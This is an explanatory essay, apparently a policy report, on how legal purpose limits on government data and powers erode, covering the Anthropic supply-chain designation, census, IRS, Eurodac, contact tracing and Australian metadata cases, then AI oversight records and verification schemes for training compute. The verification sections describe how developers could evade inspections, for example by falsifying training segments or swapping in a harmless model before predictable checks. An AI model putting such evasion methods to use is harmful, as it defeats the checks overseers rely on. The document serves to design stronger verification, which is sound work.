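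The D.C. Circuit's majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, relied on the statute's broader wording. According to the National Law Review, they held that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude in the ordinary sense of the word when it trained the model not to do certain tasks. Anthropic argued that "sabotage" and "maliciously" limit the meaning of the whole phrase, so the government must show a bad motive. The majority disagreed because "manipulate" does not always imply ill will, and in § 4713 it ends both the list of things a person might do to a product and the list of resulting harms. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as accepting that the company may have "noble intentions". Their test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because "adversary" and "subvert"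 suggest hostility.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, relying on the old rule that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the specific words before it. She therefore read "otherwise manipulate" to cover only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government brand any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction the government dislikes.

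The contrast between the statutes supports Katsas's reading, since Congress could have reused the older definition in 2018 but chose broader words. But his reading makes "sabotage" and "maliciously" almost redundant, because anybody who sabotages a product also manipulates it. The National Law Review points out that it would also cover a software company able to cut off a customer for not paying. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether it would cover a logistics firm that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection. The Pentagon reasonably wants to know that a model will do the tasks it is bought for, but it could meet much of that need by choosing another supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do.

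The wording decided whether Anthropic fitted the definition, but it explains only part of the difference between the rulings. Both statutes require a finding about less intrusive measures. Lin looked for evidence that Hegseth had considered any, while the D.C. Circuit credited his preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each system. Lin found that the designation was retaliation for criticism, while Katsas found "no causal connection" between the two. The appeals court had already shown caution in April, when, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it refused to suspend the designation after weighing one company's financial losses against judicial management of military AI during an active conflict. A judge who defers that much may uphold a doubtful use of even a narrow power.

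On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, complaining that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks one is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

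The § 3252 designation counts as exposed and reversed, since it took effect before Lin stopped it. The § 4713 designation still stands for now, and whether it is repurposing depends on whether Henderson or Katsas read the statute correctly. If Henderson is right, officials used a law against saboteurs on a supplier with inconvenient terms, and a court let them. If Katsas is right, the government stayed within the very broad power Congress had given it. The Pentagon's contractors still may not use Claude in their work for it, so Anthropic's victory in California changed little for that work. Another National Law Review article reports that Lin made her injunction permanent, but the injunction does not cover § 4713. A narrow definition in one law does much less to limit officials when they can use a related law with a wider one.

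### The census, before and after 1942

The US census act of 1929, which governed the 1940 count, restricted the answers to statistical use and let only sworn staff examine individual returns. The Second War Powers Act, which President Roosevelt signed on 27 March 1942, allowed the Commerce Secretary to give any census record to another agency for use in the conduct of the war if the agency's head asked for it in writing. This provision applied regardless of any other law, so officials could share the records without reinterpreting the 1929 restrictions.

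In August 1943 Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau asked for the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, and the Census Bureau sent a list of 79 people within about a week. The historians Margo Anderson and William Seltzer found the correspondence and made it public in 2007. Early in 1942, before the new law existed, the bureau had also given the army tables showing where Japanese Americans lived on the West Coast, which the army used in removing more than 110,000 people to camps. The confidentiality rule did not forbid those tables because they named nobody. A purpose limit on individual records did not protect people whom the government was targeting as a group.

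The use ended in 1947 because the wartime power expired, and it came to light sixty years later. The closest category on the outcome scale is "exposed and reversed", but the two events were unrelated, so "reversed" overstates how well the safeguard worked.

The postwar record is much better. Congress restated the confidentiality rule in 1954, with a prison sentence of up to five years for employees who break it. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that the Federal Trade Commission could demand a company's own file copies of its census forms, and Congress closed that gap the next year. In 1980 FBI agents came to a census office in Colorado Springs with a search warrant for census forms but left without them. In 1982, in *Baldrige v. Shapiro*, the Supreme Court refused to let local governments see address lists they wanted to use to challenge the count. The Justice Department's lawyers concluded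 in 2010 that even the Patriot Act, the broad surveillance law passed after the attacks of September 2001, did not override census confidentiality. The 1980 and 1982 attempts belong in the attempted-and-blocked row.

The postwar census statute stands out because it leaves little room for inventive legal interpretation. It restricts census answers to statistical purposes, and none of its few exceptions is for policing or national security.

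### Tax records and deportation

American tax law took the other approach, making tax returns confidential and then setting out a long list of exceptions for who may see them and why. Congress wrote these rules into section 6103 of the tax code in 1976, after Richard Nixon tried to use tax records against his opponents. One exception lets the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) share some information with an agency investigating a crime unrelated to tax, if the agency supplies the taxpayer's name and address and explains why the information is relevant. Most deportation cases are civil, so the exception does not cover them.

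On 7 April 2025 the Treasury, which oversees the IRS, and the Department of Homeland Security signed an agreement based on that exception. It covered people suspected of the crime of staying in the country after a final order to leave. The acting head of the IRS, Melanie Krause, resigned soon afterwards. In June, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked for the addresses of 1.28 million people. The IRS supplied about 47,000 on 7 August.

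The courts treated the agreement and the transfer differently. Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to block the agreement in May 2025 because on paper it followed the exception, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that decision in February 2026. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, in the same Washington trial court, examined what the IRS did under the agreement and suspended the data sharing in November 2025. She found, among other things, that the IRS had released addresses when ICE had not supplied a proper one. In February 2026 she put the number of unlawful disclosures at about 42,700. That month Judge Indira Talwani in Massachusetts barred ICE from using the addresses it had received. Kollar-Kotelly's suspension and Talwani's order were both preliminary.

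The address requirement makes the requesting agency show that it already knows whom it is investigating. Without it, agencies could use the IRS to find people. The bulk transfer has been exposed and provisionally reversed, but the reading of the exception that made it possible still stands, because the D.C. Circuit accepted that the IRS may give out addresses when a request is in order. ICE could therefore try again with a request that meets the requirements.

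### Eurodac's added purposes

The EU used published legislation to change the purpose of Eurodac, the fingerprint database that Dekkers gave as an example of drift. A regulation of December 2000 created the database, which began operating in January 2003. Its stated purpose was to help determine which member state was responsible for an asylum claim. If a person gave fingerprints in Greece and later applied for asylum in Germany, the German authorities would find the match and could ask Greece to take the case.

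A 2013 regulation gave police forces and Europol, the EU's police agency, access to the database from July 2015 to investigate terrorism and other serious crimes. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, had objected that the Commission had not shown that police needed this access. The final text required police to search their national fingerprint records first, show reasonable grounds in a specific case and refrain from routine bulk comparisons. A third regulation, adopted in May 2024 and applicable from June 2026, goes much further. It expands the database's purposes to include controlling irregular migration and identifying people for return. It also adds facial images and personal details, lowers the minimum age for taking data from fourteen to six, and extends storage for people caught crossing a border irregularly from eighteen months to five years.

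Officials followed the law at each stage, and police access can be defended as democratic because elected governments and the European Parliament voted for it. But the people whose fingerprints were in the system by 2013 had given them for an asylum procedure, usually without any real choice, and had no say in the change.

### Amendment and reinterpretation

In the 1942 census and Eurodac cases, the legal limits failed because legislators openly amended them. In the tax case and, on Henderson's view, the § 4713 designation, they failed because they were reinterpreted. Better drafting can make a statute harder to reinterpret, but it cannot stop a later legislature from rewriting it.

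A written purpose delayed amendment and led to some conditions on access. European police waited more than twelve years for access to Eurodac, and it came with restrictions. Congress opened the census less than four months after the attack on Pearl Harbor. These cases suggest that the delay is shortest in an emergency, when the people in the database are likely to need it most. Only the expiry date in the 1942 act undid an amendment, because keeping the power would have required another vote. Eurodac's new purposes continue unless repealed.

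Narrow definitions protected best against reinterpretation because they describe something a court can look for. Lin could hold the Pentagon to the word "adversary", and Kollar-Kotelly could check whether addresses were missing without second-guessing anyone's view of public safety. With a purpose such as "protecting national security", a judge has to decide whether an official's prediction is reasonable, which the D.C. Circuit was reluctant to do.

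Criminal penalties added less protection than their severity suggests. Willfully disclosing a tax return can bring five years in prison, and Charles Littlejohn, an IRS contractor, received that sentence in January 2024 for leaking the returns of Trump and other wealthy people. The penalty works best against someone acting alone and against the agency's wishes. An employee who releases records on the instructions of superiors, backed by a legal opinion, is hard to convict of willful wrongdoing, and the prosecutors work for the same government. The tax code also lets people sue over unlawful disclosure for at least $1,000 each time, but the government is not liable if the disclosure came from a good-faith misreading of section 6103. This defence can protect the government when it reinterprets the law to allow more disclosure. Europe's fines are similarly uneven, since the GDPR lets each member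 state decide whether its public bodies can be fined at all.

Penalties may still help an official who wants to refuse. A census clerk facing a warrant can point to a law that makes it a crime to hand over the forms. In the tax case, according to press reports, acting IRS head Doug O'Donnell turned down a Homeland Security request for about 700,000 people's addresses in February 2025 because of the privacy law, and the agency's acting general counsel refused a later request from ICE. The IRS still handed over addresses that August, and it took lawsuits to stop the sharing.

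Standing to sue, the right to bring a case because one has suffered a definite harm, mattered more. Anthropic had lost identifiable contracts, knew exactly who had acted against it, and filed both cases within five days of receiving the Pentagon's letter. It won an injunction in California before the end of March. Even a company's suit can come to nothing if officials withdraw the measure first, as they did with the June export-control order.

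Taxpayers were in a weaker position. The IRS did not notify them in advance, so organisations sued on behalf of their members, and Kollar-Kotelly ruled more than three months after ICE had received the addresses. A court order to stop using a list cannot make officers forget where somebody lives. The 79 people on Morgenthau's list had no case because the 1942 act had made the disclosure lawful. The letters recording it also stayed in the archives until most of those people were probably dead.

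## Does keeping less data prevent later misuse?

The Census Bureau could send names to the Treasury in 1943 because it still held everyone's answers from 1940. Data minimisation limits misuse even when officials ignore the rules on how data may be used, or legislators repeal them. A later government can still order an agency to start collecting data, but it cannot obtain records that were never made or have already been destroyed.

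To keep less data, an agency can collect fewer details, leave records with the people they describe, keep totals instead of individual entries, or delete records on a schedule. Deciding which details to leave out often starts with asking what a document is for. During the pandemic, prisons in the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate stamped inmates' vaccination certificates with the abbreviation for "prison", so anyone who later checked a certificate could guess where its holder had been. The law required only the name and address of the person responsible for the vaccination. The prisons changed the stamp after a complaint, according to LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz's *Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz 2021* (2022), the annual report of the state's data protection commissioner. Totals can still be misused, as when the US Army used census tables that named nobody against Japanese Americans in 1942.

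### Contact tracing in Singapore and Germany

Covid contact tracing is close to a natural experiment, because governments built systems for the same purpose at about the same time but stored very different amounts of data.

Singapore launched its TraceTogether app in March 2020. Phones running the app, and later portable tokens, exchanged coded identifiers over Bluetooth when they came close, and each device stored the codes it received. If a user tested positive, the health ministry collected the stored codes and decoded them with a key that linked them to registered users. The government had promised to use the data only for contact tracing, but in January 2021 Desmond Tan, a minister of state for home affairs, disclosed that police could obtain it under the Criminal Procedure Code, the South China Morning Post reported. Bloomberg's *Singapore Used Contact Tracing Data in Case Involving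 Murder* (2021) reported that police could require someone involved in an investigation to produce a phone or token.

Singapore's police had asked for TraceTogether data once, over a murder in May 2020, but got nothing useful because the suspect's phone did not have the app (Tan, 2021, speech on the *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*). The government admitted its error in not mentioning that the Criminal Procedure Code applied to the data, and in February 2021 it passed a law that lets police use the data for seven categories of serious crime, including murder, rape and kidnapping. An officer of at least inspector rank must make each request, and the Criminal Investigation Department must approve it. Using the data for a lesser offence is a crime. Some members of parliament preferred Australia's approach of barring police from using its tracing app's data, but Tan replied that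 every country is different. By April 2022 the police had made no further request, according to Shanmugam (2022), in *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data*.

Singapore belongs in the bottom row of the outcome scale, "left standing", because the legislature legalized the new use after the fact. The request returned no data by luck, since a suspect with the app would have had a list that the ministry could decode. The ministers' count also excludes SafeEntry, the check-in system for shops and workplaces, which the same law covers.

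Germany had two systems at once, so the same police forces dealt with both. People used Luca, a privately run app, to check in to restaurants and events by scanning a code, and its central server kept a record of every visit. Two layers of encryption protected the visitor's identity, with the venue holding one key and the health offices the other. In *Preliminary Analysis of Potential Harms in the Luca Tracing System*, Stadler, Lueks and colleagues (2021) warned that the server could expose a good deal of information without either key. Phones contacted it directly at each check-in, revealing their internet addresses, and people who arrived and left together probably knew each other. Anyone who coerced or subpoenaed the operator could exploit this information undetected, and the only safeguards against this were procedural rules.

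In November 2021 a man died after a fall outside a restaurant in Mainz, and police and prosecutors asked the local health office for the guests' details. The office obtained data on 21 people from the operator of Luca, a contact-tracing app, and passed it on, according to LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz's *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft* (2022). 9to5Mac's *Contact tracing app data misused by police* (2022) says the authorities apparently faked an infection to get it. If so, the encryption worked as designed, and the people with the keys used them for the wrong reason. The operator told reporters that it often received police requests and routinely refused them, according to DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022). But this request came from a health office, so it looked like a normal use of the app.

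Since November 2020, Germany's Infection Protection Act had allowed the use of such data only for contact tracing, and in January 2022 the authorities involved conceded that they had broken this rule. By March the chief prosecutor's office in Koblenz had reviewed the case and decided that the access was lawful, according to Ministerium der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz's *Nutzung von Corona-Kontaktdaten* (2022), a report by the state's justice minister. He offered to give the reasons only in a closed session. The same office approved the use of paper guest lists in two investigations of attempted manslaughter and one of suspected gang theft. It did so after weighing the guests' privacy against the seriousness of the crimes, although the Act banned any use other than contact tracing. It objected to the police's use of a paper slip to identify a man who had sexually insulted a waitress.

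That dispute became moot when collection ended. The state stopped requiring contact details in February 2022 and cancelled its Luca contract, and the federal rules on collecting contact details lapsed in March. The minister told the committee that unlawful use was no longer a concern "for purely factual reasons". The Mainz case therefore counts as exposed and reversed, although it left the prosecutors' reading of the law in place.

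Germany's other system, the Corona-Warn-App, used the exposure-notification design that Apple and Google built into their phones. Each phone generated a random key every day and broadcast short codes derived from it, which changed every ten to twenty minutes. Nearby phones stored these codes for fourteen days. Users who tested positive could upload their daily keys, and every other phone then downloaded those keys, recomputed the codes and checked them against those it had stored. The server held no record of who had met whom, and no office had a list connecting keys to names. Someone who seized two phones might in principle match the codes on one with the keys on the other, but there was no central store for police to request.

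| System | Who could turn a record into a name | Known police use | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceTogether | The health ministry | One request, nothing useful | A law allowing use for seven categories of crime |
| Luca | A health office and the venue together | Data on 21 people in Mainz | Breach conceded, then access judged lawful; contract cancelled |
| Paper guest lists | Anyone who picked them up | Five cases in Rhineland-Palatinate | Lawful for serious crimes, unlawful for an insult |
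| Corona-Warn-App | Nobody | None known | None |

These numbers are probably too low. Berlin kept no statistics on police requests for tracing data, according to the city interior department's 2022 answer to a member of parliament (Senatsverwaltung für Inneres, Digitalisierung und Sport, *Datenabfragen durch Sicherheitsbehörden bei Luca-App-Betreibern und Gesundheitsämtern*). The comparison still suggests that keeping records on phones offers limited protection by itself. TraceTogether also kept records on phones, but Singapore's health ministry could turn the codes into names.

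The Corona-Warn-App collected no personal contact data, which left the police nothing to request but also meant health offices could not use it to trace anyone. Staatskanzlei Rheinland-Pfalz's *Ihre Anfrage nach Landestransparenzgesetz vom 5. Mai 2021* (2021) cited this limitation in reply to a citizen who had asked in May 2021 why Rhineland-Palatinate was keeping Luca when more than 70 security experts had objected to it.

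### Compulsory storage in Australia

A 2015 Australian law required phone and internet companies to keep their customers' metadata for two years, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest no. 89 2014–15*. Metadata shows who contacted whom, when and from where, but not the content. The law also reduced the number of agencies that could obtain metadata without a warrant to 21, according to Computerworld's *Dozens more government agencies accessing metadata*, or 22 by the industry's count. Earlier users had included the animal welfare charity RSPCA and the National Measurement Institute.

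Other bodies then used section 280 of the older Telecommunications Act, which lets companies disclose records where another law requires or authorises it. An agency could therefore cite information powers in its own statute. The Communications Alliance, the industry's trade body, identified 81 organisations beyond the intended list, including Australia Post, local councils and a regional squad against illegal dumping. The number may have reached 100 or more, according to iTnews' *Telstra worried about how data retention scope-creepers store what they extract*. Telstra, the country's largest phone company, complained that some of these bodies asked for too much, did not always pay and might be storing the data unencrypted. Councils wanted metadata to pursue minor traffic offences, unlawful tree removal and bill posting, according to OzSpeedTest's *Government agencies skirting metadata laws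 to access telco data*.

Answering requests cost the companies money, so they had a reason to complain, but they also received the requests and were well placed to count them. The figures show that Parliament narrowed one route of access and required companies to keep two years of records, while leaving the other route open. They do not show that access grew from 22 bodies to 100, because many bodies had used metadata before 2015.

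In 2020 a parliamentary committee recommended repealing the relevant part of section 280 and issuing national guidelines for enforcement agencies within 18 months (barnoldlaw, 2020, *Metadata Retention*). The practice was still in place more than a year and a half after the committee reported, when the Alliance said it was "disappointed and bewildered" that the government had not responded (iTnews, *Metadata collection "loophole" costs telcos millions*).

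The governments of Singapore and Australia each made the mistake of announcing a limit on a new data set without dealing with an older, general law that already applied to it. A drafter may never find every such law, but no law can make an agency hand over data it doesn't hold.

### What would an AI oversight body need to keep?

Article 78 of the EU AI Act has applied this idea to AI oversight since August 2025. The Commission, national market surveillance authorities and the private bodies that certify high-risk systems must keep what they learn confidential, in particular to protect trade secrets, source code, inspections and national security. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers. They must secure the data and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it.

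Article 78 protects company secrets as well as personal data, so it covers material that the GDPR does not. But it sets no deletion date, and the authority holding the data decides when it no longer needs them. Article 78 also leaves intact any duty to provide information under national criminal law, so a prosecutor may be able to demand a file until the authority deletes it. Singapore's police got access to TraceTogether data through a duty of this kind.

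Fixed periods would help. For the imaginary Model Safety Office, a reasonable schedule might look like this:

| Record | Why the office needs it | When to delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict, scores, test version and model identifier | Comparing models and answering appeals | Several years after the model leaves use |
| Full transcripts of dangerous answers | Checking a disputed score | When the appeal period ends |
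| Working jailbreaks | Retesting after a fix | When the fix passes |
| Model weights | No need, if tests run on the developer's machines | Never collect |
| Chip identifier, owner and site | Tracing diverted chips | When the chip is destroyed; earlier owners after a few years |
| Chip-hours per large customer | Finding undeclared training runs | After a few months, keeping totals |
| Names of individual researchers | No need; one company contact is enough | Never collect |
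| Log of which official opened which record, and why | Catching misuse by staff | Years after the record itself |

Under this schedule, the immigration service would learn little from the register of large computing users, which would list companies but not their foreign staff. The service could still ask the cloud companies for the customer records they keep for billing. Data minimisation also does not limit the power to block a release, because officials can hold up a model for political reasons without keeping any file on it.

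### The case for a long memory

A strict deletion schedule can make an oversight office worse at its job. If the office discovers that a fault in its scoring software made last year's models look safer than they were, it needs the transcripts to correct the scores. If a released model later helps somebody carry out an attack, investigators will want the test records to find out whether testers saw a warning sign. A company that suspects the office of delaying its model to please a minister needs the records of the testing queue, and an official responsible for such a delay would benefit from deleting them early.

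The evidence for this objection is strongest for records of an agency's own conduct. Rhineland-Palatinate's police log every database query, and the state's data protection commissioner, LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz, reports that the logs exposed many officers who had looked people up for private reasons. The commissioner opened 13 cases in three years, with fines of €200 to €2,000. Historians could expose the 1943 census disclosure because the letters had survived. An AI oversight body should therefore keep records of its own actions much longer than records about other people. A search log also reveals something about the people searched for, but each entry needs only the official, the time, the file number and the reason.

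The same police force's file on violence at sports events offers a useful model for records about others. The file, in operation since July 2021, leaves out people's companions and minor offences such as insults. An entry generally lasts one year. The police must then review it and either delete it or, if there has been a further offence, keep it for another year. A tester could similarly delete each jailbreak after a set period unless a review finds a new reason to keep it.

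The office could also send old transcripts to a sealed archive at a separate institution, which would open them only on a court's order and for listed reasons such as an incident inquiry. This would stop a new director from browsing the files, but a legislature could unseal them as easily as Congress opened census records in 1942.

The office could instead keep only a hash of each file, a short string that a standard formula computes from the file's contents. Changing a single character changes the hash. If the developer keeps the transcript and the office keeps the hash, the office can later check that the transcript it receives is unaltered. But the hash can't replace a lost file or help anyone rescore a test. Short, predictable data is also easy to recover from its hash. One graphics card can compute billions of hashes a second, so it can find a ten-digit phone number in seconds by trying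 them all. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing prevents this, as long as the number stays secret.

The EU's AI Act already leaves files with the developer by requiring providers of high-risk systems to keep their technical documentation for ten years and show it to authorities on request. TechGDPR's *AI Data Retention Strategy under the GDPR and the EU AI Act* distinguishes these system records from personal data, which companies must erase once it has served its purpose. A developer under investigation has a reason to lose a damaging file, so the office would need both the hash and a rule that a missing file counts as a failed test. Other agencies could also go directly to the developer, as Australian councils went to the phone companies. The companies had to answer lawful requests, but they also told Parliament who was making them.

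## Can a check reveal compliance and nothing else?

If a developer keeps its own test files and the oversight office holds only their hashes, the office still has to read a file whenever it wants to check one. Privacy-preserving verification would let the developer prove compliance without showing the file. Cryptographers have known how to do this for mathematical statements since the 1980s, and physicists have done it with objects in a laboratory. Nobody has done it for the training of a frontier model. Better engineering may make that possible, but there would still be the question of who decides what the check looks for.

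### Commitments, proofs and signatures

A commitment lets someone fix an answer now and reveal it later. Suppose a developer must declare today how much compute a training run will use, but wants to keep the figure from competitors until release. It hashes the figure together with a long random number and sends the office only the hash. When the developer later reveals both numbers, the office hashes them again. A match shows that the developer did not change its answer, though the answer could still have been false.

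A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) credit Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff with the idea. Ordinary proofs usually reveal more. For example, the natural way to prove that a number is not prime is to write down its factors, which reveals them. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, explains that a proof can avoid this if the two sides interact and make some of their choices at random.

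They illustrate the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags that hold the same number, say 37, and wants to convince Bob that they match without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large number at random and pours that many marbles into both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs, counts the marbles and finds that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair. If those buckets held 5,812 marbles each, Bob now counts 5,849 in both. He can conclude that the bags match, but he can't tell how many of the 5,849 marbles in each bucket came from a bag.

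Alice could try to hide a difference between the bags by rigging one pair of buckets. She would succeed only if Bob left that pair unopened, which has a one in ten chance. A second round cuts that chance to one in a hundred. How much Bob learns about the number in each bag depends on how widely Alice's random numbers vary. If he knew that she never used more than 5,820, he could infer from the total of 5,849 that each bag held at least 29.

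Another approach is attestation, in which a chip signs a description of the software it is running, using a secret key that the manufacturer put into it. Nvidia's H100 can already do this, according to Ansari. Attestation works for programs that are much too large for a zero-knowledge proof, but anyone relying on it has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the key.

### The warhead protocol

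This problem arose first in nuclear arms control, where an inspector who sees too much of a warhead can learn how to build one. Treaties between the United States and Russia have limited deployed strategic weapons, which inspectors can check by counting missile silos, submarines and bombers. A treaty that also covered warheads in storage would require inspectors to confirm that an object in a container is a warhead.

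The older answer is an information barrier, a machine that takes the secret measurement, analyses it internally and shows the inspector only a green or red light. Between 1996 and 2002, Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on such checks in the Trilateral Initiative. The checks confirmed only that an object contained plutonium, that the plutonium exceeded a minimum mass, and that its mix of isotopes fell within agreed limits. Once two countries have agreed on such thresholds, the host knows exactly which fakes will pass.

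The inspection machine is also hard to trust. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* describes two possible abuses: an inspector could siphon off the secret data, and the host could tamper with the machine so that harmless objects pass as warheads. Both sides have to examine a complicated machine, which will probably stay with the host between inspections.

Glaser and his co-authors wanted a measurement that never records the secret. In the 2012 version, the host loads two detector arrays with the same random pattern, giving each pixel a value from 0 to 7. A beam of neutrons passes through a reference warhead into one array and through the test object into the other. Each pixel adds its count to its starting value and wraps round after 7, so a pixel that starts at 5 and receives 4 ends at 1. Either array alone still looks random. Subtracting one from the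 other cancels the starting pattern and, if the objects match, leaves only noise. In computer simulations, the subtraction showed a clear difference when the test object was missing 800 grams of plutonium, or contained lead or plutonium dioxide instead.

The authors published the idea in *Nature* as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). The later design, which Glaser and Goldston (2015) presented at Los Alamos, works like this:

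1. The host secretly preloads two arrays with a "negative" of the reference warhead's neutron image.
2. The inspector chooses at random which array to use on the reference and which on the test object.
3. Neutrons passing through a matching object fill in the negative, leaving a featureless image. A different object leaves a visible pattern.

A host with a fake warhead could load one array with a negative of the fake, but this works only if the inspector happens to pair that array with the fake. The host therefore has an even chance of passing one round. Glaser and Goldston gave the inspector's confidence as 50% after one round and 95% after five. Halving the host's chance of passing with each round gives a slightly higher figure after five, just under 97%.

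Sébastien Philippe of Princeton and colleagues, including Glaser and Goldston, reported the laboratory demonstration in *Nature Communications*. They compared objects without revealing sensitive information about them, according to Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*. The objects were blocks of ordinary metal, so the experiment showed that the measurement works but did not test it on a warhead or against a host trying to cheat. No treaty is known to have used the protocol. Glaser told Princeton Alumni Weekly that negotiations had not yet addressed verifying warheads, partly because doing so might expose classified information.

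The protocol proves only that two objects match. If the reference is a dummy, a perfect match means the other object is a dummy too. The inspectors therefore have to establish by some other means that the reference is genuine.

### Re-running a training run

AI training has a similar problem, because a regulator needs a developer's weights, data and settings to tell whether the developer broke a rule, but these are valuable secrets. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a five-step scheme to check rules such as a cap on total compute or a ban on certain training data.

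1. At random moments during training, firmware on a chip pauses it briefly and hashes the part of the model's weights in its memory. The developer stores the weights, and the chip keeps the hash where only the firmware can write. If the moments were predictable, the developer could swap in a harmless model just before each one.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript, which consists of the settings, the data in the order used, and full copies of the weights at regular intervals. The inspectors receive only hashes of it.
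3. Inspectors pick chips at random from an ownership register, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. The developer must supply a transcript that accounts for each hash.
4. The developer loads the real transcript into a small cluster of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster confirms that the transcript matches the earlier hashes. It then re-runs randomly chosen segments of the training, each from one saved copy of the weights to the next. The results should be very close to the saved copies, but not identical, because hardware adds small errors.
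5. If the segments hold up, a program on the cluster checks the transcript against the rule and reports whether the developer complied.

Inspectors do not have to repeat the whole run. If the developer falsified a share $f$ of the segments and inspectors re-run $k$ of them, chosen at random, the chance of missing every false one is $(1-f)^k$. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

$$1-(1-f)^k$$

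With 5% of segments falsified and 50 checked, that is $1-0.95^{50}$, or about 92%.

| Share falsified | 10 segments checked | 50 checked | 250 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 92% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The result depends on how many segments inspectors check and hardly at all on how many exist. If all segments are the same length, checking 50 out of 1,000 takes 5% of the original compute, and checking 50 out of 10,000 takes 0.5%. By the same formula, a developer who falsifies one segment out of 1,000 to hide a batch of forbidden data has about a 95% chance of escaping 50 checks. Sampling therefore works better for rules about the size of a run than for rules about a small part of its contents.

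The formula assumes that re-running a false segment always exposes it, and nobody can yet guarantee that. Researchers have built fake transcripts that fooled the original version of the test, and Shavit left a provably secure method to future work. One defence is to make the developer commit to its data and settings before training begins, when it cannot know which weights the chips will record. That doesn't work well for reinforcement learning, which frontier developers now rely on heavily, because the model learns from its own attempts and so much of the data does not exist in advance.

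Shavit also suggests that inspectors keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, so that a cheat cannot prepare for them. But a developer that does not know what the secret tests are cannot know whether they all concern the rule it agreed to.

A second random sample, of chips, is meant to catch undeclared training runs. Shavit estimated that, assuming 10 million chips, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 a year to have a 90% chance of detecting a run of about $10^{25}$ operations anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors; the IAEA had 280 in 2021. The estimate leaves out older chips that lack the necessary security features and chips that owners keep out of the scheme.

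The scheme collects more than its purpose suggests. One snapshot does not show whether it came from a large run or a small one, so developers would have to report hashed transcripts for every run that touched a sampled chip, however small. The hashes hide the contents, but the reports would still record much ordinary research. The scheme covers only specialised data-centre chips, not personal computers, and Shavit argued that this limits how far an authoritarian government could overreach with it. The limit is useful because a government would have to install new equipment to bypass it.

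### FlexHEG

FlexHEG would put the check next to the chip, so nobody would have to bring a transcript to a neutral cluster. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes its two parts. The first is a guarantee processor, a small general-purpose computer with an openly published design, which monitors what the AI chip does. In the stronger version, all the chip's communication passes through this processor, which might replace the chip's usual network card, so an inspector wouldn't have to trust the AI chip's internal workings.

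The second part is a secure enclosure around both. An enclosure used to check past work only has to show afterwards that somebody opened it. One used to enforce a promise about future work must also disable the AI chip before an intruder can take control. Engineers cannot yet guarantee that any enclosure would withstand a well-funded state that has the chip.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) uses counting compute as its main example. Suppose 10,000 chips each perform $10^{15}$ operations a second for 100 days, for a total of $8.64 \times 10^{25}$ operations. If every chip published its own count, an outsider could work out the size of the cluster and how long the developer used it. Under the paper's proposal, FlexHEG, the processors would exchange encrypted, signed messages and combine their counts without counting any computation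 twice. The outsider would receive one signed claim, for example that the developer trained this model with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. A claim of this form discloses neither the exact total nor other technical details.

The processor could also enforce rules, for instance by refusing to continue a run above a certain size unless the developer adds particular safety features. Petrie and colleagues make this enforcement optional. They suggest that processors might have to install new firmware about every three months or be blocked. The updates would fix security holes and could change the rules. Petrie and Aarne add that an update could even change the conditions for accepting later updates.

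Compulsory updates would create regular opportunities to repurpose the device. Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could control their approval, and the encryption does not determine who does.

### What is ready, and what it costs

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper drawing on 18 expert interviews, identifies six largely independent ways states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect the technical methods to remain open to evasion until research makes substantial progress.

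In April 2026 Ansari similarly judged that proof of training, FlexHEG claims and attestation strong enough for governance still require research and development. Attestation is closest to ready because its basic functions are already sold, but he reported that confidential computing on AI chips did not yet work across many chips at once, and frontier training uses thousands.

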